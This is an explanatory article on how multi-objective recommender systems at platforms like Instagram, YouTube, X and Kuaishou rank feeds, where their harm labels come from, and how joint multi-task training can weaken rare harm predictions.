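# Do multi-objective recommender systems trade harm reduction for engagement?

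## How a recommender with several objectives builds a feed

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, and in what order. Such systems build the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. When YouTube began recommending videos in 2008, it ranked them by popularity alone. Large recommenders now predict many things about each item, such as whether the viewer will watch it to the end, share it, hide it or report it, and combine these predictions into one ranking score. Engineers call these systems multi-objective because they are designed to serve several goals at once.

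Some of a recommender's goals increase viewing time, and with it advertising revenue. Others protect people by reducing dangerous videos, abuse and evenings that users later regret. These goals can conflict, and the fear is that platforms then sacrifice protection. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether that happens, let alone at which step. Companies publish little documentation of their systems, so most public knowledge of the common design comes from company descriptions, code that X has released and insiders. Stray, Halevy and colleagues drew partly on their own experience at several large platforms when writing *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

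### From a request to a shortlist

In the design that Stray and colleagues describe, people and software remove items that break the platform's rules before anyone requests a feed. Billions of items may remain, and running a large neural network on all of them whenever somebody opens the app would take too long and cost too much. The system therefore works in stages, starting with models that need little computing power and saving the more demanding ones for the few items that are left.

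Instagram's Explore section, where users discover new photos and videos, is a well-documented example. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, a retrieval stage gathers up to 1,500 candidates, many of them similar to things the user has engaged with before. A small neural network cuts these to 100, and a much heavier network then scores them. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a similar sequence through the code that X published in 2025, starting from about 1,700 posts.

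The early stages already reflect some of the system's priorities. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a retrieval model trained to predict engagement, such as likes, and a small ranking model trained to predict which items the heavy network would rank highest. A video that people readily like therefore has a good chance of reaching the shortlist before any prediction about harm has counted against it, and the small model will tend to reproduce whatever balance between goals the later scores contain. The system does apply some checks early, dropping objectionable images and heavily reported posts from a user's history before it searches for items similar to ones the user has liked.

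Some companies have started to replace the stages with a single generative model, which produces a list of items much as a language model produces words. *GenPage* (2026) describes Netflix's test of one on its homepage against a mature multi-stage system. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that most generative recommenders still only supply candidates to a separate ranker. Even OneRec, which pioneered the single-model approach, did best with a separate ranker. In an online test, OneRec's own top choices raised time in the app by only 0.01% over the existing pipeline, while letting a second model pick among its 512 candidates raised it by 0.54%.

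### One network, many predictions

Suppose one of the 100 shortlisted items is a two-minute video in which a man recommends a kitchen spice as a cure for arthritis. The heavy network takes in data about the video, the viewer and what the viewer has done before, and outputs a probability for each outcome it has learned to predict. Each of these outcomes is called a task. This example uses five: the viewer watches to the end, likes the video, shares it, taps "Not Interested", or reports it. Real systems have many more. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post, and Meta lists over 100 prediction models behind Facebook's feed.

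In the simplest design, data about the viewer and the video first pass through layers that all tasks share. Training adjusts the numbers in these layers, called parameters, based on the errors from every task. The shared layers produce a general description of how the viewer and the video fit together. Each task then has its own small stack of layers, called a task tower, that turns this description into one probability. *Effective Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Task Recommendation Models* (2026) calls this the intuitive way to go from one task to several.

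*Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey, notes that sharing layers lets the tasks learn from one another's data, and that one network takes less storage and computation than five. The first advantage should matter a good deal for predicting reports, since very few viewers file one. A report tower can build on what the shared layers have learned from an enormous number of ordinary views. But the same layers must also serve the other tasks, and a change that improves one prediction sometimes worsens another. Engineers call this the seesaw effect.

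One remedy is to replace the single shared stack with several parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each task, a gate sets how much weight each expert gets on a given input. For the spice video, the gate for reports might give more weight to an expert that responds strongly to medical claims, while the gate for watching to the end gives more to one that responds to pacing. In practice, experts seldom divide the work so neatly. *SMES* (2026) traces the designs from the shared stack to multi-gate mixture-of-experts (MMoE) and then to progressive layered extraction (PLE). In MMoE, all tasks share the experts and each task has its own gate. PLE adds experts that serve only one task. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes MMoE's use at YouTube, an early large user, which adopted it because the site's ranking objectives competed.

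### From predictions to an order

Five probabilities do not yet give the video a place in the feed. For that the system needs a ranking formula. Meta calls the one for Explore a value model. It is a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one outcome, and each w is a ranking weight for how much that prediction counts. Predicted clicks and likes raise the score, while predicted unwelcome outcomes, such as a tap on "see less", lower it because their weights are negative. The table shows the calculation for the spice video and a harmless cooking video, using invented numbers.

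| Outcome | Spice video | Cooking video | Ranking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Likes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Shares | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Taps "Not Interested" | 0.04 | 0.01 | −5 |
| Reports | 0.01 | 0.0005 | −20 |
| **Score** | **0.60** | **0.63** | |

The spice video does better on all three positive outcomes, but the cooking video gets a slightly higher total score because the formula subtracts 0.40 from the spice video's score for the two negative outcomes. Meta applies the same principle to Facebook's feed, where it uses predicted reports, hides and angry reactions to reduce a post's distribution.

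These ranking weights are easy to confuse with the weights engineers give each task during training. A training weight determines how much a task's errors count when the network adjusts its parameters, so it affects how good the predictions are. The system applies the ranking weights later, to the finished predictions.

Platforms can still change the feed after scoring the items. On Explore, Meta may remove or lower an item because of a separate score for potentially harmful content, and may reorder the list so that the same author does not appear twice in a row. YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, using classifiers that it trains on the judgements of human evaluators. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's 2026 code selects 50 posts and shows 35, because visibility checks run after ranking and will remove some. Harm can thus count against a video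 at several stages. The stage matters because a report tower built on shared layers competes with other tasks, whereas a classifier that a company trains separately does not.

### What counts as an objective

Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, watching or lingering. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which companies measure by sessions or daily active users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop with people from seven major platforms, draws a similar distinction. High engagement doesn't guarantee retention, since someone can watch for three hours tonight and delete the app next month. Engagement also covers several quantities, and optimizing for one can reduce another. When YouTube added watch time in 2012 to a system that had relied on clicks,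 views fell by 20% at once.

A harm objective is a goal of showing less abusive, dangerous, misleading or unwanted content. A wellbeing objective is a goal of leaving users better off, either by their own later judgement or by some measure of their welfare. YouTube has a wellbeing objective. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos they rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

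Harm and wellbeing objectives can conflict. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat and would presumably give it five stars. Harm signals are also hard to separate from engagement. A report is an action on an item, but Cunningham and colleagues classify it as a user control, along with "see less" and blocking.

A minority objective is one with few labels (recorded outcomes from which the model learns), a small training weight or a small ranking weight compared with the others. An objective can meet one of these conditions without meeting the rest. In the table, reports have the largest ranking weight of the five objectives, but they would still have by far the fewest labels.

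### When one goal costs another

Whether a company must give up engagement to reduce harm depends on the ranking it already uses. Suppose it can choose among four rankings. The first yields 60 minutes of viewing per user per day, with 10 harmful views per 1,000. The second yields 58 minutes with 6 harmful views, the third 55 minutes with 8, and the fourth 50 minutes with 2. A company using the third can switch to the second and improve on both measures, but a company using the first or second can reduce harm only by giving up viewing time.

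A company using the 55-minute ranking can get more viewing and less harm by switching to the 58-minute ranking, so it faces no trade-off. The 60-, 58- and 50-minute rankings make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Along the frontier, reducing harm means giving up viewing time, and in this example the second reduction takes more time than the first. Going from 60 minutes to 58 removes 4 harmful views per 1,000 for 2 minutes of viewing, while going from 58 to 50 removes another 4 for 8 minutes.

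A ranking formula can have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can test only a small subset of the possible weights, because each test needs many users and a long run. So when a company finds that one safer ranking lowers engagement, an equally safe ranking that nobody has tried might lower it less.

### Four senses of "maximise"

People often say that platforms maximise engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could mean four different things.

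In a recommender system, "objective" could refer to any of four things. The first is a company goal, a total that a whole firm or a team uses to judge itself, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. The second is a team goal over 6 to 12 months, which companies measure against a holdout, a group of users who do not receive the new features. The third is a launch metric, a change in clicks, views or quality during a one- or two-week test that companies consider when deciding whether to release a new feature. The fourth is a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

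A claim can be true of a ranking formula but false of the goal behind it. A company whose goal is retention may still rank posts by predicted clicks and likes, because clicks arrive within seconds and retention takes months to observe. A formula can also include a term against unwanted content that is there to increase engagement, which is easier to miss. Meta describes an automated way of tuning Explore's ranking weights in which engineers choose one metric to improve, limit how far certain others may fall, and let the procedure search. If the chosen metric is engagement, the procedure will set the weight on "see less" to whatever value produces the most engagement within those limits.

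A company can have a goal of reducing harm without including a term for it in the ranking formula. YouTube, for example, set a goal of keeping views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, and it demotes such videos to meet it. A platform's harm objective is therefore fairly weak evidence of how its feed is built.

### Inaccurate or outweighed

The spice video lost to the cooking video by 0.03. Two different faults could have put it first.

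In one case, the network was trained on too few reports, so it estimates the chance of a report at 0.002 when the true figure is 0.01. The formula then subtracts 0.04 for reports instead of 0.20, which raises the score to 0.76 and moves the spice video to the top. In the other case, the network estimates the chance correctly, but the company has set the ranking weight for reports at −4 instead of −20. The formula again subtracts 0.04, so the score is still 0.76 and the viewer sees the same feed.

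A harm prediction can be inaccurate, or it can be accurate but outweighed by other predictions. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction in X's ranking system, treating the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement. Most industrial recommenders also build the two separately: *UMRE* (2025) describes a multi-task model that predicts behaviours, followed by a step that merges the predictions. The merging step need not use fixed weights. In *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026), a second neural network learns from users' recorded actions how to combine the scores. Someone still chooses which actions that network learns from, so the judgement is made there instead of in the weights.

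Better architecture can help with the first fault. Well-designed experts and gates may raise the predicted chance of a report from 0.002 to 0.01, which is enough to put the cooking video back on top if the weight is −20. With a weight of −4, even a perfect prediction leaves the spice video in first place. A more accurate model also improves the combinations available on the frontier. If the company could previously get 60 minutes of viewing with 10 harmful views per 1,000, it might now get 60 minutes with 7 or 62 minutes with 10, and the architecture does not determine which it picks. A company may be more willing to raise the weight on a prediction that produces fewer false alarms, but it still has to decide to do so.

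An outsider needs both the weights and some test of the predictions to tell the faults apart. Bekavac and Mayer found that the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest parts of X's 2025 code to inspect. X published its ranking weights in August 2026, but according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it withheld the systems that use Grok, its own language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Outsiders can now look up how heavily X counts a predicted report, but they still can't check how often the Grok systems are right.

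## Where harm and wellbeing labels come from

A network can learn to predict that someone will report the spice video only from earlier reports of similar videos. Platforms automatically record billions of clicks and views, but examples of harm are much scarcer because a person has to notice the harm and record it. That person may be a paid rater, or a user who taps a control or answers a survey about one video or the whole app.

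### Reports, blocks and "Not Interested" taps

A tap on "Report" or "Not Interested" shows that one viewer objected to one item strongly enough to act, but few people give this kind of feedback. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 internal Facebook analysis in which users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about that work, Jonathan Stray said that 1% or 2% of people use feed controls.

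De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, counted how often users flagged videos in KuaiRand, a public dataset covering 27,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou for a month in 2022. About 29% of users flagged at least one video. Of those users, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and over 95% fewer than one in 100.

The lack of a flag is also poor evidence that a user welcomed a video. Among users who flagged at least one video, nearly 9% flagged a video on a repeat viewing after not flagging it the first time. On average, they watched it for half a second the first time and almost 11 seconds when they flagged it. Their first viewing was therefore already in the data as unflagged. De Toni and colleagues suspect that these users had skipped the video at first or found the several taps needed to flag it too much trouble.

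How many people complain depends a good deal on the form, so platforms are partly responsible for the scarcity of harm labels. Arturo Bejar led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), his evidence to the Senate, reports that only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed an early version of Facebook's form for bullying and harassment. After his team rewrote it in language tested with teenagers, 82% did, even though the new form had more steps. Cunningham and colleagues mention a platform that increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as showing the control on every item.

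People also game reports, sometimes reporting or blocking an account to reduce its reach among everyone else. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or by giving each user a trust score. But a cap also limits the effect of reports on a video that really has upset thousands of people. Even so, these signals are useful. When Facebook used dismissals of posts to train a "dislike" prediction and added it to the ranking, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

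### Classifiers trained on human ratings

A platform can pay people to rate items against written guidelines, then train a classifier on those ratings to predict ratings for the remaining items. Each item's score is the same for every viewer. YouTube uses this method to identify borderline videos to demote.

Raters can label content without waiting for a viewer to get upset, so the number of labels depends mostly on budget. Rare harms use up that budget quickly. If one view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a rater working through a random sample will review an average of 999 acceptable views for each violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses its existing safety models to sample riskier items more often. A statistical correction then adjusts for this, so that the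 estimate still reflects what users saw. For the same number of labels, the method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations.

The bigger weakness is that raters see a post without knowing the person who received it. A party photo that looks harmless to a rater can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited. Bejar testified that well over 90% of the issues users reported to Facebook broke no company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers marked as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to his team. A classifier trained on outsiders' ratings will miss many of these cases, even if it predicts those ratings accurately.

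Raters also disagree. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), two research assistants judged whether each of 300 YouTube videos was conspiratorial or extreme. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disputes, so the final labels partly reflect that person's judgment of what counts as conspiratorial or extreme.

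### Surveys about a single item

The most direct way to learn how a video affected someone is to ask them. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already training models to predict users' answers to survey questions about individual items. Platforms usually survey users at random, so a determined group can't flood a survey the way it can flood the report button.

Survey answers are extremely rare. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a survey on Kuaishou with one question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary joint training, the behavioural data overwhelm these answers. Kuaishou shows the question only after the viewer has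 watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so someone who immediately swipes away from a disturbing clip will usually not see it.

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this difference at TikTok, which asks some viewers whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, whether it is sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise objectionable. They trained a second model to predict how likely each viewer was to respond, and weighted each answer by one divided by that probability, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding counts as 50 and one from someone with a 20% chance counts as 5. Predictions improved most for the people least likely to respond. Among the quarter least likely to answer the satisfaction survey, the chance that the model gave a disliked video a higher predicted probability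 of dislike than another video rose from 71% to about 86%. The correction only works for differences that the second model can detect, and it doesn't fix answers that people give at random, a problem Yu and colleagues left for future work.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people rarely chose anything below 4, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

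Many item surveys don't include a question about harm. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey on how well a video matches the viewer's interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey. Another Meta survey, which Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Retentive Relevance*, asks whether people intend to return for similar content. A viewer fascinated by miracle cures could give the spice video the highest rating on both surveys.

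Predicting the answers is hard. One platform told the 2024 workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, though some did better. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, which can be enough to improve a feed on average over millions of views but is too weak to predict how one person will feel about one video with much accuracy.

### Surveys about a user's whole experience

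Some harms come to light only when a platform asks users about their experiences over a period of time. In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed users about 22 kinds of bad experience. CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000. According to Instagram's internal slides (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, the survey asked each person about five of the 22, and 51.6% said they had experienced at least one in the past week.

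That share would have been higher with all 22 survey questions included, but they covered app crashes and too many ads as well as bullying and self-harm. Bejar told the Senate that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience each week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that 2% of the reports led to a removal. Out of 10,000 users, that means 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it, and about one report led to a removal. If his 51% came from the same survey, the low reporting rate is partly unsurprising, since few people report a crash.

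The answers on specific harms are more informative. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 19% said they had seen nudity they did not want to see, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). In a deposition quoted in the article, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". He is right that they can be imprecise. Instagram's researchers first found that 24.4% of this age group had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13%. But both figures are far higher than user reports would suggest.

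These surveys can show whether a product has improved. Instagram also asked a holdout group many of the same questions, with enough people to detect a difference of one percentage point, and found that recent changes had reduced the share of users bothered by violent images. The surveys are much less useful for training a ranking model. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, where there is no ranked post to label.

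### Why general wellbeing is hardly ever a task

To train a task, engineers need an outcome for each pair of viewer and item. The typical user in the part of KuaiRand that De Toni and colleagues analysed watched 4,623 videos in a month. Suppose such a user says at the end of the month that life has become less satisfying. The answer doesn't show which videos contributed, or whether the cause was a bad month at work. If engineers copied the answer onto every video, the spice video would get the same label as a clip of a friend's wedding.

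The effects are also small. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that even substantial ranking changes typically moved broad measures, such as general wellbeing or political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point. An experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 6,400 people per group for an effect of 0.05 and 160,000 for an effect of 0.01. Few ranking tests survey nearly that many people.

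In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users whose ranking had been changed to favour "meaningful social interactions" with users who had been held out of the change for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing. If the groups were of equal size, the survey could probably have detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so this is decent evidence that the change had little effect on the average recipient's general wellbeing.

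The holdout comparison is much weaker evidence about Facebook's effect on wellbeing. Both groups were using Facebook, with different rankings, so the comparison can't show what either group would have been like without it. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, diet videos that most viewers ignore may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Some effects also reach both groups, because publishers write for the ranking that most users have, and people in the holdout see those posts too.

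Political attitudes raise the same problem. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a 2020 experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, with no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a study that instead questioned Twitter users after each tweet. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking left people with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed. Both findings may be right, since reactions to single tweets can fade within the hour or can add up in ways that an experiment on individual users misses.

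A recommender can't learn to predict an outcome that has no label, so the ranking formula has no prediction to weight. If the spice video persuades somebody to put off seeing a doctor, the system records only a completed view and perhaps a like. Ranking can reduce an unlabeled harm only when that harm happens to correlate with something the platform measures. In a 15-day test in 2020, for example, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Watch time doesn't help in this way in KuaiRand, where people watched flagged videos for about the same share of their length as other videos. Bejar testified that at Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist", and he thought the gap affected management as well as software.

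### Public datasets

Researchers outside the companies have had little data to work with. De Toni and colleagues knew of no public dataset besides KuaiRand that recorded explicit negative feedback separately from low ratings and skips. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) introduced two datasets that pair people's preferences with content warnings. One joins 22.9 million film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens to 137 warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a site where volunteers vote on whether a film contains things such as torture or a dead animal. A warning applies if at least 75% of the votes are yes. The other covers 306,111 stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 36 kinds of warning and 45.9 million interactions.

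In a preliminary test, standard personalised algorithms recommended proportionally fewer works with warnings than users already had in their histories. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't transfer easily to a video feed, because people choose a horror film knowing roughly what is in it, and a warning about blood marks something that some viewers want to avoid and others enjoy. The film labels are also incomplete. About 79% of possible film-warning pairs have no votes, so a recommender that favoured obscure films could look safer than it is.

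### Labels from language models

Language models can now do much of the raters' work. Pinterest has used one to label a sample of viewed content every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues report that it produces about 100 times the output of human reviewers and costs roughly 95% less per label. The resulting estimate of how many views go to content that breaks Pinterest's rules, as a share of all views, correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a platform relying on reports alone would get a rather different picture of its problems.

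When harm is rare, even a very accurate labeller produces many false alarms. Take a million views, of which 1,000 break a rule, and a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everything else. It finds 900 real violations and flags 999 acceptable views, so the measured rate is 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%. Pinterest can correct the total if it knows the model's error rates:

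true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (share of violations caught − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, which is the true prevalence. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which flagged views were mistakes. That is enough for Pinterest, which uses these labels only for measurement. If a ranking model were trained on them, more than half of its "harmful" examples would be wrong, although Dobi and colleagues note that most false alarms are borderline material.

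Vaguer categories are harder to label. The language model in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* found 88% of the conspiratorial or extreme videos, but 38% of the videos it flagged were neither, according to the settled human labels. Models may also be biased towards certain kinds of content. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that several companies' models favoured news, negative language and strong opinions when choosing posts to recommend. Choosing posts is a different task from labelling them, but a company would be wise to check its labels for the same biases.

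Some researchers use language models to label what a post expresses. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that used a language model to score posts on X for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes as people scrolled, and moved them up or down the feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues labelled posts for 19 values from a well-established psychological theory, such as caring and achievement, and let users choose how much weight each value got. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the resulting feeds from their usual ones, though less easily when they had combined many values. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean an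 identical order).

*Alexandria* (2025) extends the approach to 111 values. Its model's labels were closer to the average human rating than individual raters' were, with a mean error of 0.45 against 0.61. But the project had first dropped the values whose labels depend most on who is reading. *Whose Values?* (2025) starts from this disagreement between readers and adapts the model to how each person reads a post. In principle, such a model could learn that a party photo will hurt one classmate, but it would need examples from that classmate, and most people rarely supply any.

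## How training tasks together makes one worse

Shared layers let the tower that predicts reports learn from billions of ordinary views, but they can make its predictions worse than those of a model trained only on reports.

### One loss for all the tasks

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are. Each task has its own loss, and training tries to make a weighted sum of them as small as possible. *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* gives the usual form, which in simplified notation is:

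total loss = λ₁L₁(s, a₁) + λ₂L₂(s, a₂) + … + λₙLₙ(s, aₙ)

Each L is one task's loss, and each λ is that task's training weight. The shared parameters, s, appear in every term, while the parameters of the first task's own tower, a₁, appear only in the first term.

At each step, training computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly the opposite way. It updates a tower's parameters using only one task's gradient, but updates the shared parameters using the weighted sum of every task's gradient. If two gradients in that sum point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the larger one determines which way the shared parameters move.

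Engineers measure this conflict by the cosine of the angle between two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative number means they conflict. *FISHER* (2026), a study of image recognition, tracked the cosine in networks that both identify aquatic species and mark out their shapes. In two versions without protection against conflict, the cosine repeatedly fell below zero during training. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) traces the idea to Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun, who in 2018 treated joint training as a problem with several competing objectives, and to Tianhe Yu's team, which in 2020 identified interfering gradients as a main obstacle.

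### An example with one shared parameter

Take a network with a single shared parameter, t, and no towers. The engagement loss is (t − 1)², which is zero at t = 1. The harm loss is (t + 1)², which is zero at t = −1. Engagement has a training weight of 1 and harm has a weight of 0.05, so the total loss is:

(t − 1)² + 0.05(t + 1)²

Between −1 and 1, the two gradients always point in opposite directions. The total is smallest where the weighted gradients cancel:

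2(t − 1) + 0.1(t + 1) = 0, so t = 1.9 / 2.1 = 0.905

At that point the engagement loss is 0.009 and the harm loss is 3.63. A model trained on harm alone would have set t to −1 and reached a harm loss of zero.

Changing the training weight only moves error from one task to the other. With a harm weight of 1, t is 0 and both losses are 1. With a harm weight of 20, the original losses are swapped, with 0.009 for harm and 3.63 for engagement. These results all lie on a Pareto frontier of prediction errors, unlike the earlier one of viewing time and harmful views, and no weight makes both losses small.

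If the harm task has its own parameter, m, that multiplies t before the harm prediction, the harm loss becomes (mt + 1)². Both losses are then zero at t = 1 and m = −1, for any positive training weights. The small weight on harm now affects only how quickly training reaches that solution. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the engagement error near the solution halves about every 3 steps, and the harm error halves about every 70.

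The private parameter solves the problem by reversing a sign, so two goals can be opposed without their tasks conflicting in training. A platform may want more completed views and fewer reports, but its predictions of both could depend on whether the spice video promises a miracle cure. Shared layers that detect such promises help both towers, since one can use the information to raise its estimate of a completed view and the other to raise its estimate of a report. The platform's preference for fewer reports enters later, through the negative weight in the ranking formula.

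Tasks conflict when they need different information and the shared layers are too small to hold both. Suppose telling a real doctor from an actor in a white coat helps a lot in predicting reports but hardly at all in predicting completed views. Training may then fill the shared layers with details that predict viewing and leave out the difference between doctor and actor. A report tower that receives only the output of those layers cannot recover that difference, however many private parameters it has.

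### Rare outcomes

Rarity makes this more likely. In a yes-or-no task, the tower produces a number called a logit, which a fixed function turns into a probability, p. With the standard loss for such tasks, the gradient on the logit is p minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the prediction is calibrated, the event really does happen in a fraction p of cases, and the expected squared gradient is:

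p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For a task with a 20% positive rate, such as watching a video to the end, this is 0.16. For a task with a 0.01% rate, it is about 0.0001. The common task therefore supplies about 1,600 times as much signal per view, so estimating the rare task's logit equally precisely would take about 1,600 times as many views. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of this quantity, so it differs by a factor of 40.

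Networks train on batches of examples. *STEM* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 4,096 in its tests of recommenders on public data. A batch of that size would contain about 819 positive examples of the 20% task, but about two in three batches would contain no positive examples of the 0.01% task. A larger training weight makes each report count for more, but it adds no new reports to learn from.

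This shortage also affects private parameters. Kuaishou's network predicts dozens of outcomes, and *HoME* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the common ones can have 100 times the positive rate of the rare ones. When the company gave each task its own experts, the gates for some rare tasks hardly used them and put most of the weight on the shared experts, which learned mainly from common tasks. The private experts had probably received too few useful updates to improve the predictions much.

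The cleanest test of imbalance comes from metallurgy. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained a network to predict the hardness, electrical resistivity and a third property of alloys. Kang kept the number of hardness measurements at 800 and varied the number of resistivity measurements. With 1,000 resistivity measurements, the network explained 83% of the variation in hardness. That rose to 87% with 5,000, then fell to 67% with all 52,388. A moderate amount of resistivity data may have improved the hardness predictions, but a very large amount clearly made them worse.

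Kang also found that the hardness and resistivity gradients were, on average, almost exactly at right angles. (The paper's abstract gives angles of 66 to 75 degrees, which does not fit the measured cosines.) A big task can apparently harm a small one without opposing it on average, by taking up most of the training. In the main comparison, Kang weighted hardness 65 times as heavily as resistivity, but this did not prevent the harm. The jointly trained model explained 72% of the variation in hardness, while a separate model explained 83%.

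### Negative transfer and the seesaw effect

Engineers can check whether joint training has hurt a task in two ways. They can compare the joint model with a model trained on that task alone. If the joint model predicts the task less accurately, this is called negative transfer. They can also compare two versions of the joint model, which can reveal the seesaw effect.

A seesaw effect can occur without negative transfer. For example, a model trained only on reports might give a reported video a higher score than an unreported one 80% of the time, while a joint model does so 84% of the time. A new version of the joint model then predicts completed views better, but its figure for reports drops to 82%. This is a seesaw effect without negative transfer because the joint model still predicts reports better than the separate model does. These percentages are values of AUC, a standard measure usually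 written as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, named the seesaw effect after finding it in Tencent News's video recommender. They trained models on seven days of logs and tested them on the eighth. The eight days covered 46.9 million users and about 1 billion samples. The two tasks were to predict whether a video would play for longer than a set time (a valid view) and what share of it the user would watch (completion).

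The table compares several joint designs with single-task models. The valid-view column uses AUC and the completion column uses mean squared error. In both columns, a positive number means better predictions.

| Design | Valid views | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard sharing | −0.0047 | about 0 |
| Asymmetric sharing | +0.0036 | −0.0025 |
| Sluice network | +0.0038 | −0.0008 |
| MMoE | +0.0016 | +0.0001 |

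In hard sharing, all tasks use one stack of layers. In asymmetric sharing, which Tang and colleagues devised for the comparison, one task can use the other's lower layers but not the reverse. A sluice network learns how much of each task's internal results to mix into the other's, and uses the same mixture for every video. PLE improved both tasks.

The Tencent team considers a change of as little as 0.001 in either measure enough to significantly change its live results. By that standard, hard sharing caused serious negative transfer for valid views. Replacing it with a sluice network removed that problem but made completion worse, which is the seesaw effect. MMoE was the only one of the four designs to improve both tasks, though its gain on completion was so small that it could easily be noise.

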